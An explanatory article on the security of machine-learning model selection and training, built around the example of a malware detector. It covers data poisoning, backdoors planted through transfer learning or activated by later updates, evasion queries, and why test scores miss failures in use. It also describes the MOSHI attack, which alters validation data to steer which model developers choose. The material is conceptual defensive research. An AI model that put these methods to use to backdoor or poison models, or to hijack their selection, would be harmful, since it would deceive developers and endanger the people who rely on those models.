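# The security of model selection and training, and why tests in development miss failures in use

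## What happens to a model between its choice and its use, and where can it be attacked?

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by its developers. To build a model that filters e-mail or reads X-rays, developers collect examples, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until its outputs fit those examples. The developers then test the model on examples they kept back, before anyone relies on it. They control nearly everything about this test, including where the examples come from, who labels them and which version of the model runs. Once the model is in use, other people supply the inputs, and some of them want it to fail. Research on the security of model selection and training covers how an attacker can interfere before a model goes into use, and why a model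 can score well in testing despite that interference or ordinary faults.

A malware detector, a program that sorts files into malicious and harmless ones, is a good example because people whose income depends on evading it will study it from the day it is released. Security software was also an early target of poisoning attacks, in which an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first such attacks to a system that generated signatures for computer worms (2006) and to spam filters (2008).

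### The life of a malware detector

*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025), a technical report from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), divides the life of a model into nine stages: data acquisition, data curation, model design, build, training, testing, deployment, results and updates. The detector's developers begin by deciding where their files will come from and who will label them. Suppose they accept uploads from customers and from public malware collections. An attacker could, for example, upload harmless programs that all contain a piece of code they plan to put into later malware, so that the finished detector treats that code as a sign of a harmless file. Checking the labels would not reveal the attack, because every label is correct. ETSI considers poisoned data very hard to detect in general, because training sets are large and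 often come from many sources. Careless collection can degrade the data in much the same way, even without an attacker.

The developers then clean the files, convert them into a form that a model can process, such as a list of the system functions each program calls, and divide them into three sets. They use the training set to fit candidate models, the validation set to choose between them, and the test set to estimate the chosen model's performance. Because the developers split the files after collecting them, files that an attacker slipped into the collection can end up in all three sets.

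Next the developers list candidate models. They might try a decision tree and several neural networks, each with different hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the number of layers or the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters). They might also use transfer learning, which means downloading a model that someone else trained and adapting it to their own files. Whoever published that model then influences the detector. The adapted model can inherit a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input meets a chosen condition, called the trigger. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns in *Machine learning principles* that an attacker who knows which public model the developers started from can also develop an attack on the public copy and use it against the detector.

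During training, the procedure repeatedly runs a candidate over the training set and adjusts its parameters until its accuracy is good enough. The developers decide how long training lasts, whose computers do the work and which software libraries they use. An attacker with access to the code may not need to tamper with the data. Vassilev and colleagues include control of source code among an attacker's possible capabilities, including the code of the random-number generator and third-party libraries. ETSI describes an attacker who modifies the learning algorithm so that the model errs on certain samples but still performs correctly on the client's test set, which means the client's acceptance test doesn't reveal the attack.

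The developers now compare the candidates on the validation set and keep the one that scores best. This step, model selection, often depends on small differences between scores, so an attacker who can alter some validation examples may change which candidate the developers keep without modifying any of the candidates.

The test set comes last and, ideally, the developers use it only once. They decide what score is good enough for release and whether to also use adversarial testing, a deliberate search for inputs that make the model fail. ETSI notes that proving a model behaves correctly on every possible input is often intractable because there are too many inputs. A planted fault therefore passes the test if it affects only files that the test set does not contain, so an attacker has little reason to tamper with the test itself.

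At deployment the developers choose the hardware, perhaps compress the model to fit it, and decide whether the detector returns only a verdict or a confidence score as well. Once the detector is in use, a malware author can change a file, submit it, look at the verdict and try again. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries to evade a classifier. That figure is for classifiers in general, and unlike an altered photograph, an altered malware file must still run and do its damage. Confidence scores make evasion easier because they show whether a change helped. Other attackers use queries to copy the model or to find out whether a particular file was in its training set. An intruder who gains access to the stored model can replace it.

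New malware keeps appearing, so the developers retrain the detector and send out updates. Each update gives attackers the earlier opportunities again. If files from customers' machines are added to the training set, some of those files come from attackers. ETSI also warns that an attacker can plant a backdoor during training that is activated by a later update of the parameters, long after the original tests.

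### What the attacks damage

Whether a detector is secure depends on the threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most send queries and read the answers. In gray-box attacks, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its parameters. Black-box attacks are the most practical, but researchers also study white-box attacks to see how a system performs against the worst-case attacker. For the malware detector, a modest threat model would describe a malware author who wants to get one program past the detector, can buy a copy of it, and can change only that program.

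Security specialists sort the resulting damage by three properties. Integrity means that information and processing stay accurate and complete, availability means that authorised users can use a service when they need it, and confidentiality means that nobody else can get at protected information. Poisoning can harm availability by making the detector flag so many harmless files that customers switch it off, or integrity by letting one family of malware through. A backdoor mainly harms integrity, and the attacker must both plant the behaviour during training and later send a file that carries the trigger. An input attack, or evasion attack, also harms integrity, but it alters only the file and leaves the model unchanged. Queries that extract training data or copy the model harm confidentiality, which the NIST taxonomy discusses as privacy.

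The borders between these categories are not firm. ETSI places training-data poisoning that leads to wrong results under availability, and explains elsewhere that a function that does not meet its specification is not available to the user. Vassilev and colleagues would put much of the same damage under integrity. The difference matters when reading a test score. Poisoning that makes a detector generally worse will show up on a clean test set, but poisoning that changes the verdict on a few chosen files barely moves an average over thousands. An attack on confidentiality need not change any verdict, so accuracy does not measure it.

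### Why official guidance singles out training

ETSI calls training the most critical phase because it establishes the system's baseline behaviour, though it later calls it only one of the most critical. In the report's summary, only training and deployment have machine-learning-specific challenges to all three of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Data acquisition and curation have such challenges to integrity, testing to availability, and upgrades to both integrity and availability.

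An attack on training can have wider consequences than an attack on inputs. A fault introduced in training goes into every copy of the model, and the attacker has to introduce it only once, whereas someone who attacks inputs has to work on each file or find an alteration that works for many. Attacks on training may still be less common, because anyone with a copy of the detector can attack its inputs, and far fewer people can reach the training process.

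ETSI finds that model design raises no security challenges specific to machine learning, only those common to all software. Britain's NCSC had already taken the opposite view in *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), which treated a model's capacity, meaning how complicated a pattern it can express, as a security decision. A model with too little capacity performs poorly on unusual cases and is easier to trick. If it has too much, the training data cover less of the space of possible inputs, the model behaves unreliably in the uncovered part, and attackers have more spare room among the parameters to hide malware. NCSC advised developers to start with simple, interpretable models and justify anything more complex, but conceded that no formal process for model selection existed.

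NCSC kept this position when it revised the principles on 22 May 2024 (the date is from DataGuidance's *UK: NCSC updates ML security principles*). The revised text has a principle on choosing a model for security as well as performance, and it adds memorisation of training data to the dangers of excess capacity. It also acknowledges that a model with too much capacity may perform and generalise well, so anyone who selects models by validation score may choose the one with the most room for unreliable or hidden behaviour.

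NCSC has the better argument here. The choice of a model's capacity determines how much of its behaviour the data leave open, and ordinary software involves no equivalent choice, so it is hard to see this as a generic issue. But both bodies rely on expert judgement, and neither presents measurements of how much risk a larger model adds. European guidance has never been uniform on this either. ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lists model selection and building as a separate phase from training and tuning. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) goes beyond describing the problem and presents a standard, EN 304 223, with minimum security requirements for the whole life cycle. According to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, the risks the standard addresses include data poisoning and weaknesses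 that arise from complex training and deployment practices.

### What a test score guarantees

Some notation makes it possible to say exactly what the developers know once the detector has passed its test. Let f be the finished detector, x a file and y its true label. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) puts a number on each mistake; in the simplest case the loss is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. Let P be the development distribution, the source from which the training, validation and test files all come. The expected loss of f under P is

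R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P,

where E stands for the average over everything that P could yield, each file weighted by its probability. With the simple loss above, R_P(f) is just the probability that the detector gets a random file from P wrong. Nobody can compute it, since nobody has all the files. The developers compute the average loss on their n test files, the measured loss, and use it as an estimate.

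The estimate is good under certain conditions. The developers must have fixed f before they looked at the test set, and each test file must be an independent draw from P. If the loss also lies between 0 and 1, the measured loss is right on average, and a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how far off it can be:

Probability(|measured loss − R_P(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

With 10,000 test files, the measured loss falls within about 1.4 percentage points of R_P(f) in at least 95% of the test sets the developers might have drawn. The bound holds for both a decision tree and an enormous neural network, so developers can use held-back data to estimate a model's average error without understanding the model.

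Each condition can fail. Malware comes in families of near-identical variants, so 10,000 files may contain only as much information as far fewer independent ones. If the developers compare 1,000 candidates on the same 10,000 files and keep the winner, the bound has to cover all 1,000 at once, and the margin grows from 1.4 to about 2.3 points. The winner's score also tends to overstate its performance, because it came first partly by luck on those files. Developers therefore choose a model on the validation set and measure it on the test set. If they adjust the model after seeing the test result, the test set becomes a second validation set.

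Even when every condition holds, the guarantee concerns an average under P. It gives no assurance about a particular file or a rare kind of file, and it extends to future files only if they too come independently from P. Files in use come from a different source, the deployment distribution Q, and the loss that customers experience is R_Q(f). The distance between that loss and the one on the developers' test report splits into two parts:

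R_Q(f) − measured loss = (R_P(f) − measured loss) + (R_Q(f) − R_P(f)).

The bracket R_P(f) − measured loss is the sampling and selection error, which comes from using a finite test set and choosing the model by its results on that set. The bracket R_Q(f) − R_P(f) is the deployment gap. The equation holds because R_P(f) cancels, and it separates problems that need different remedies. Suppose the detector errs on 2% of 10,000 test files and on 7% of files in use. If the developers ran the test properly, sampling error plausibly explains at most 1.4 of the 5 percentage points of difference, and the deployment gap accounts for at least 3.6. Testing on ten times as many files from P would cut the sampling margin by a factor of about three but wouldn't change the deployment gap.

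ETSI cites a malware detector for mobile apps that Millar and colleagues tested on almost 70,000 malicious and harmless samples. It held up against four techniques that malware authors use to disguise code, and ETSI says the design has the potential to cope with future techniques too. It may, but R_Q(f) includes the loss on files disguised in ways nobody has invented yet, and no sample of existing files measures that loss directly.

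Attackers make the deployment gap harder to estimate because they make Q depend on f. A change in customers' habits would alter the incoming files regardless of which detector the company chose. A malware author, however, looks for files that this particular detector gets wrong and sends more of them, so a blind spot that affects one file in a million under P can account for a large share of the malicious files in use. Researchers found a universal evasion attack, meaning one alteration that works across many inputs, against a commercial malware detector from Cylance. Vassilev and colleagues class this as a demonstration rather than an attack in the wild, but they also describe real attacks on a commercial phishing-page detector. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 adversarial ones, made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking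 and blurring. If a company retrains its detector in response to such attacks, f changes, and attackers start adapting their files to the new detector, which changes Q again.

The other attacks affect different parts of the equation. Poisoning changes f, and if it happens before the developers split their data, it also changes P, so the test set accurately measures performance on a distribution that the attacker has altered. A backdoor can leave R_P(f) low but raise R_Q(f) once files with the trigger arrive. If an intruder swaps the model after the test, the equation no longer holds, because the f in use must be the f that the developers measured.

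The equation also describes one model at a time. Two candidates with the same measured loss on a large, clean test set have nearly the same R_P, but the guarantee does not limit how much their R_Q can differ.

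## Why can models with equal test scores behave differently in use?

Suppose the developers of the malware detector train the same network twice, on the same files and with the same hyperparameters, and both copies err on 2% of the test set. The copies may still give different verdicts on files unlike those in the test set, because neither training nor testing constrained those verdicts. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that have nearly the same expected loss under P but behave differently elsewhere.

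Let F be the set of models that the procedure could return, R_min the lowest expected loss under P that any of them achieves, and ε a small tolerance. The near-optimal models are

F* = {f in F : R_P(f) ≤ R_min + ε}.

If developers compare models only by their loss on data from P, they have no reason to prefer one member of F* to another. F* may well contain a model that would do well under Q, but the developers may end up with a different one.

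A two-parameter model of an epidemic has the same problem. Its parameters are β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the average number of days they stay infectious. While almost everybody is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate only this difference. The pairs β = 0.2, D = 10 and β = 0.6, D = 2 both give growth of 0.1 a day, but at the peak about 15% of the population is infected at once with the first pair and about 1.5% with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the arbitrary value of D from which the fitting started.

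### Retraining with a different random seed

Nobody can list every member of F* for a neural network, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled from it. They retrained a model several times on the same data, usually changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. They checked that the copies scored almost equally on the ordinary test, then ran stress tests, each of which probes one required behaviour. They treated large differences in stress-test scores as a sign of underspecification if the ordinary scores did not predict the differences and sampling noise did not explain them.

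They used three kinds of stress test. A stratified test divides the ordinary test set into groups, such as patients with different skin types, and compares the model's performance across them. A shifted test draws examples from a distribution that differs from P in a known way, such as eye scans from a type of camera absent from the training set. A contrastive test alters individual examples and checks whether the output changes when it should not. For the malware detector, the developers could compare accuracy across malware families, test on files from a later month, or recompile a program and check whether its classification stays the same.

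In one case study, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, each with a different random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The seed mattered much less when the brightness changed, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. A larger model, pre-trained on far more images, did better on average (86.2% on ordinary photographs and 55.5% on pixelated ones), but its copies still varied by 1.9 points when the contrast changed. For both models, accuracy on the ordinary test predicted accuracy on the corrupted photographs weakly at best.

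These figures also show that underspecification explains only part of the drop in performance. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50 copy's score by 56 points. Most of that drop was common to all the copies, so choosing a better seed would have recovered only a few points. D'Amour and colleagues argue that their method understates the problem, because developers make many arbitrary choices besides the seed, such as the optimisation algorithm and the batch size (the number of examples per training step).

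Their case study on language found larger differences. They pre-trained BERT, a language model, five times and adapted each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The ratings of all 100 models correlated about equally well with human ratings (0.87 to 0.90). The researchers then replaced the subject of a sentence with "a man", "a woman" or a profession, and measured how much more similar each model rated the sentence about the profession to the one about a woman than to the one about a man. Across models, the correlation between these gender associations and the share of women in each profession in the United States ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. More accurate models had only slightly stronger gender associations (a rank correlation of 0.21), so a model did not need these associations to do the task well.

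Even simple models with similar test scores can behave differently in use, which matters because Britain's NCSC advises developers to start with simple models. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants occur together so regularly that one can stand in for another, and each model used a different selection. The models performed similarly on British patients but varied much more on patients whom the study classed as non-British, and the rank correlation between the two results was only 0.135. Developers can at least see which variants a linear model uses.

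An attacker can exploit this variation. In a theoretical analysis of a simplified neural network, D'Amour and colleagues showed that a small, carefully chosen shift of the inputs can triple the error of one trained model while barely affecting another with the same expected loss under P. The weakness comes from random choices made when that model was built, so an ordinary test score does not reveal it.

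### When the training data favour the wrong feature

A toy version of the malware detector makes the mechanism visible. Let feature a be +1 if a program encrypts documents without asking, and feature b be +1 if its author compressed it with a particular tool; otherwise each is −1. The label y is +1 for malware and −1 for harmless files. Suppose that a = b = y for every file from P, perhaps because all the malware collected so far came from one group that used that tool. The detector computes

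s = w_a·a + w_b·b

and reports malware if s is positive. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Here the slope for w_a is some number times a, and the slope for w_b is the same number times b. Since a = b in every training file, each step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference w_a − w_b keeps its random starting value throughout training. Once the sum of the weights is positive, every verdict under P is correct.

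Suppose that in use, feature a still matches the label but b has the opposite value on 20% of files, because other groups write malware without the tool and some honest programmers use it. On those files s = (w_a − w_b)·a, so the detector is right about all of them if w_a started out larger than w_b, and wrong if it started out smaller. Two seeds can therefore produce detectors that both have R_P = 0, although one has R_Q = 0 and the other has R_Q = 20%. One labelled file on which a and b differ would be enough to distinguish them, but testing on more files from P would not help, even with a million of them.

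*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives an example from image recognition. If the cars in a dataset are always in cities and the birds always in nature, a model can label the pictures by the object or by the background. Developers who want it to recognise a bird in a street have to supply the information that shape matters. Colour or texture may be a better guide for other tasks, such as reading traffic signs, so no general rule settles which feature a model should use.

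A second problem, distinct from underspecification, arises when the misleading feature predicts the label better than the reliable one on files from P. Suppose that malicious and harmless files are equally common, feature a matches the label on 95% of files from P, and feature b matches it on 98%, with independent errors. When the two features differ, b is more likely to be right, so the best detector under P follows b and has a loss of 2%. If b becomes no better than a coin toss in use, the loss rises to 50%, whereas a detector based on a would have stayed at 5%. Successful training leads to b whatever the seed, and more data from P only adds evidence in favor of b.

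D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. Their example is a classifier of skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks carried real information about the diagnosis, but they would be missing if the classifier examined patients before a doctor did. Retraining helps tell the two problems apart, because identically trained models should share a structural defect but may differ widely where the procedure is underspecified. The remedies also differ, since removing a misleading feature that P rewards lowers accuracy on the ordinary test, whereas choosing a better member of F* need not.

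D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury from the hospital records of 703,782 patients, using five random seeds for each of three network designs. The models scored similarly on the ordinary test, but their scores fell and varied more when the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test, so the time of day was not necessary for a good score.

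Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, studied models that predict ten-year survival for 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. A neural network and a set of decision trees, trained on the same data, gave very different curves of survival against cancer stage. Both sometimes predicted higher survival for more advanced cancer, which clinicians would not expect, all else being equal. The researchers asked clinicians which features should push predictions in only one direction, built these constraints into the tree-based model, and reported no loss of performance. Whether these constraints improve predictions in use depends on whether the clinicians' expectations are correct.

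### Why the winning score is too high

A short calculation gives the size of the luck in a winning validation score. Suppose the developers compare 100 candidates that all have a true accuracy of 90%, using 1,000 validation examples, and that the candidates' errors are independent. Each score is an average of 1,000 hits and misses, so its standard deviation is

s = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095,

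or 0.95 percentage points. The scores follow roughly a normal curve around 90%, and the winner's score is the highest of 100 draws from that curve. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z, and φ(z) the height of the curve there. All 100 draws fall below z with probability Φ(z)^100. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the highest draw, and hence its average:

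E[highest of 100] = ∫ z · 100 · φ(z) · Φ(z)^99 dz ≈ 2.51.

The developers should therefore expect a winning score of about 90 + 2.51 × 0.95 ≈ 92.4%. (The normal curve is an approximation, and an exact count gives about 92.3%.) The winner's true accuracy is still 90%, and it would score that on average on a fresh test set.

Real candidates tend to fail on the same hard examples, which reduces the inflation. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, the differences between candidates' scores shrink by a factor of √0.5, and the expected winning score falls to about 91.7%. If errors were independent, a validation set of 10,000 examples would reduce the inflation from 2.4 points to about 0.75.

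Selection is still useful when the candidates differ in true accuracy. Suppose their true accuracies are spread around 90% with a standard deviation of 0.95 points, the same as the sampling noise. The winner would then score about 93.4% and have a true accuracy of about 91.7%, so half of its lead over the average would be real. Selection helps much less when the models are nearly equal. The scores of the ResNet-50 copies hardly predicted their accuracy on corrupted photographs, so picking the top scorer for use on such photographs would have been close to picking a copy at random.

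### Can test accuracy choose the best model under shift?

A broader comparison is more favourable to test accuracy. For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested them on data from P and from a changed distribution. They plotted each model's two accuracies against each other on axes stretched near 0% and 100%, and on many datasets the points fell close to a straight line. They measured the fit by R², which is 1 when the points lie exactly on the line.

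Across 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the R² between accuracy on the original test set and accuracy on a careful reproduction of it was 0.997. For satellite images, with training data from 2002 to 2013 and new data from 2016 to 2018, it was 0.984. Accuracy often fell on the new data, but models that did better on the old data also did better on the new.

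This result is compatible with the one for the ResNet-50 copies. Miller and colleagues compared models with a wide range of accuracies, while D'Amour and colleagues compared copies within a fraction of a point of each other. A trend can be useful for telling good models from poor ones but useless for ranking the good ones.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images for detecting breast cancer, the new images come from a hospital not included in the training set. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

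*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports cases where higher accuracy under P went with lower accuracy under shift. ID and OOD stand for in and out of distribution. The researchers took ten pre-trained networks for Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each, varying the seed and the number of passes over the data. For nearly every network, longer training slightly raised accuracy on the familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. The pattern was clearer in a second group of models, trained to rely on different features from one another. The researchers also found inverse relationships, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets.

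Earlier studies could have missed the inverse pattern because of the models they compared. The pattern disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted only models with the same training length and put all ten networks on one graph. A study that keeps only the models with the highest accuracy under P can't show that some of the discarded models do better under shift.

Their explanation matches the second toy detector, where adding a feature that is useful only under P lowers the loss under P and raises it elsewhere. They suggest that test accuracy is a good guide when the shift is mild and a worse one as more features become misleading, though they call this ordering informal. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) add in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and irrelevant "nuisance" features together can be enough to make accuracy under shift fall as test accuracy rises. They also prove a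 lower bound on the error of a linear classifier under shift.

Teney and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown how often the inverse pattern occurs. Their clearest results come from simple classifiers on top of frozen networks, trained with a method chosen to produce variety. These results are weaker evidence about ordinary practice than Miller's thousands of models, but they show that the model with the highest test score is not always the best one for use.

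Developers who want to choose a model for changed conditions have to assume something about the change. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, set out three options for a developer with data from several domains, such as different hospitals:

- Pool validation examples from all the known domains and choose the model with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the new domain resembles the known ones.
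- Hold out each known domain in turn and choose the hyperparameters that do best on average on the one left out. This assumes that the known and new domains are all draws from a common source of domains.
- Choose by accuracy on examples from the new domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept this as a valid benchmark, because the new domain is supposed to be unseen.

They then trained 45,900 networks to compare nine algorithms on seven datasets. With careful tuning, ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, matched or beat the best published results of algorithms designed for new domains. Some of the gains credited to those algorithms may therefore have come from differences in how researchers chose hyperparameters. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) later reported a large performance gap between models chosen on the known domains and models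 chosen on the new one. It attributes the gap to misleading correlations in the validation set, which favour the wrong models.

The linear relationship Miller found between accuracy before and after a shift gives little reason to trust a malware detector, because attackers may alter its inputs to cause errors. Teney and colleagues place such adversarial inputs at the extreme end of their scale of shifts, where accuracy under P is the least reliable guide to accuracy after the shift.

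### Hyperparameters as security choices

The learning rate, which developers normally tune for accuracy, can also change how well a model resists attack. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) tested this against two kinds of black-box attack. In a transferred attack, the attacker trains substitute models, finds an altered input that fools them, and sends it to the target. In a query-based attack, the attacker finds the altered input by trial and error on the target itself.

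The researchers trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and attacked 1,000 test images. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, and could use either ten substitute models or 500 queries. Robust accuracy is accuracy on the attacked images, and clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered ones. The table shows part of the series for a single model trained on all the data.

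| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, transferred attack | Robust accuracy, query-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| 0.001 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.26 |

Developers who select by clean accuracy would choose a learning rate of 0.08 or 0.1, and the transferred attack would then defeat the model on almost every image. These rates roughly double robustness to query-based attacks compared with the lowest learning rate, although the improvement is uneven.

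Zimmer and Karame explain both trends by smoothness. A model is smooth if the slope of its loss changes little when the input changes slightly. They measure curvature, the opposite of smoothness, by σ, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. High learning rates tend to lead training to flat regions of parameter space, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Models from these regions also tend to be smooth in their inputs.

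Smoothness helps against queries because the attacker needs a larger alteration. Let g be the slope of the loss at an image, c the increase in loss needed to change the verdict, and δ the alteration. Zimmer and Karame use the bound

‖δ‖ ≥ c/‖g‖ − 2σc²/‖g‖³.

A larger σ lowers the right-hand side, so a smaller alteration may be enough. Where the loss curves upwards, it rises faster the further the attacker moves from the original image.

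A smooth loss makes a model more vulnerable to transferred attacks, in which the attacker designs an alteration to fool substitute models and then uses it on the target. The substitutes are usually smooth, and their slopes tend to point in similar directions to those of a smooth target, so an alteration that fools them often fools the target too. It is less likely to fool a target with a more irregular loss, because that target's slopes are different.

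The mathematics here is less convincing than the experiment. Zimmer and Karame give an upper limit on the probability that an attack transfers, and this limit falls as the slopes of the two models become less similar. But the limit also rises with the target's curvature, σ. Their explanation therefore holds only if the loss of similarity lowers the limit more than the added curvature raises it, which does not follow from the inequality. The lowest learning rate also more than triples the clean error, from 5% to 17%, so the models in the table differ in more than smoothness.

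Developers can find a compromise by including both attacks in the search. Zimmer and Karame tuned four hyperparameters together and obtained a single model with a clean accuracy of 0.87 and robust accuracies of 0.51 against transferred attacks and 0.30 against query-based attacks. Adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training set, did better against these attacks by 18 and 38 percentage points respectively, but could take up to 40 hours of GPU time per model.

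These numbers come from images, and malware authors face different limits on what they can change. The choice of threat model would still matter for a malware detector. Developers have reason to give more weight to query-based attacks if attackers can buy a copy of the detector and query it without limit, and to transferred attacks if it runs on a server that restricts queries.

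## Can an attacker influence which model is chosen?

Developers may choose a model because it did best on their validation set, ranks high on a public leaderboard, or comes from a publisher they trust. An attacker can influence any of these choices, but each requires different access.

### Altered validation data

Pajola, Petrucci and colleagues, in *Model Selection Hijacking Adversarial Attack*, a paper from the ESANN conference of April 2026, describe an attack called MOSHI that changes only the validation set. The training data, the candidate models and the developers' code stay as they were. Let h_c be the model trained with hyperparameters c, V the validation set, and L(h_c, V) the model's average loss on it. The developers keep

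c* = the c with the lowest L(h_c, V).

The attacker replaces some or all of V to make a new set V′. The developers apply the same rule and keep the c with the lowest L(h_c, V′).

The attacker starts from a "hijack metric" m, a property that the chosen model should have as much of as possible. Pajola and colleagues tried the loss on unaltered data (so that the developers choose a model that generalises badly), the time per prediction, the estimated energy use, and the number of active neurons, which is closely related to energy use. Each candidate gets a weight

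α_c = (m_max − m(h_c)) / (m_max − m_min),

which is 1 for the candidate with the lowest metric and 0 for the one with the highest. Suppose three candidate malware detectors take 10, 20 and 50 milliseconds per file, and the attacker wants the slowest. The weights are 1, 0.75 and 0, so the attacker looks for files on which the two faster detectors do badly. If the losses are 0.05, 0.06 and 0.08 on V but 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 on V′, the developers switch from the fastest detector to the slowest.

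A variational autoencoder produces the altered samples. This is a neural network that learns to compress examples into a few numbers and rebuild them, and can then turn random numbers into new examples. Its training loss in MOSHI is

(reconstruction loss + KL term − H)²,

where the KL term keeps the compressed numbers close to a standard distribution, and H is the average over all candidates of α_c times the candidate's loss on the generated samples. The aim is to make samples that look real and raise H. But the square makes the expression smallest when H equals the sum of the other two terms, so training can also settle on samples that mislead the selection and look nothing like real data. Petrucci, Pajola and colleagues (2025), in *Moshi Moshi?*, the preprint of the same work, observed something like this. H and the reconstruction loss followed the same trend during training, and the generated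 samples bore little or no resemblance to the originals.

The attacker must be able to read and change the validation set. In the white-box setting, the attacker also has the trained candidate models. In the setting the researchers call black-box, the attacker knows the candidates' architectures, has the training data, and trains substitutes. NIST's taxonomy would class this setting as gray-box. Such access is plausible for public datasets that come already split into training and validation sets, and for cloud services that train models on clients' data. A dishonest provider could also alter the validation data so that clients choose models that cost more to run.

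Pajola and colleagues tested MOSHI on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10) and spoken words (Speech Commands). The table shows results when the attacker replaced the whole validation set. Each value is the metric of the model chosen after the attack divided by that of the model chosen without it. A value of 1 means the attack had no effect, and a value below 1 means it lowered the metric it was meant to raise. Each cell gives the white-box result followed by the black-box result.

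| Hijack metric | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Speech Commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation error | 21.27 / 21.27 | 1.12 / 1.18 | 4.14 / 2.32 |
| Latency | 3.82 / 3.82 | 0.77 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.80 |
| Energy | 1.24 / 1.24 | 1.01 / 1.01 | not measured |
| Active neurons | 6.29 / 6.29 | 1.03 / 1.03 | 0.63 / 0.81 |

The attack was powerful on MNIST but did little on CIFAR-10, where the white-box attack on latency led to a faster model. One reason may be the range of candidate models, since the attacker can only steer the developers towards one they have already trained. MNIST had 180 candidates, CIFAR-10 had 42 and Speech Commands had 16, and Petrucci and colleagues found that the attack worked better with larger and more varied sets of candidates.

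The preprint claims an average success rate of 75.42%, which seems inconsistent with these ratios because Petrucci and colleagues counted any rise in the hijack metric as a success. A 0.9% increase in energy use on CIFAR-10 therefore counted as much as a 21-fold increase in loss on MNIST. The measure is even more lenient for generalisation. The researchers measured success on the original validation set, where the model chosen without the attack has the lowest loss by definition, so any change in the chosen model counted as a success. An attack that replaced the validation set with random noise might have scored nearly as well. The ESANN paper gives no overall success rate.

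During selection, the developers would see an ordinary run that ends with a properly trained model. They could discover the attack by looking at the validation samples, though this may not work once someone builds a better generator. Testing on a clean dataset would also help. According to the preprint, all the attacks on MNIST led to the same model, so the model that was 3.8 times slower also had 21 times the loss. A subtler attack might pick a slow model with good accuracy, which developers would notice only if they measured speed.

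Replacing the whole validation set had no clear advantage over replacing part of it, so an attacker may need to alter only a fraction of the examples. Both papers tested only hold-out selection, which uses one fixed training set and one fixed validation set. Nobody has shown whether MOSHI would still work with cross-validation, where each part of the data is used for validation once and for training in the other rounds, so the altered examples would also affect the training of the candidate models.

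### Public rankings

Developers who need a large language model often start with a public ranking instead of training candidates themselves. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model,

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b),

where a and b are the models' strengths, estimated from all the votes together. It then rescales the strengths to resemble chess ratings, on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes.

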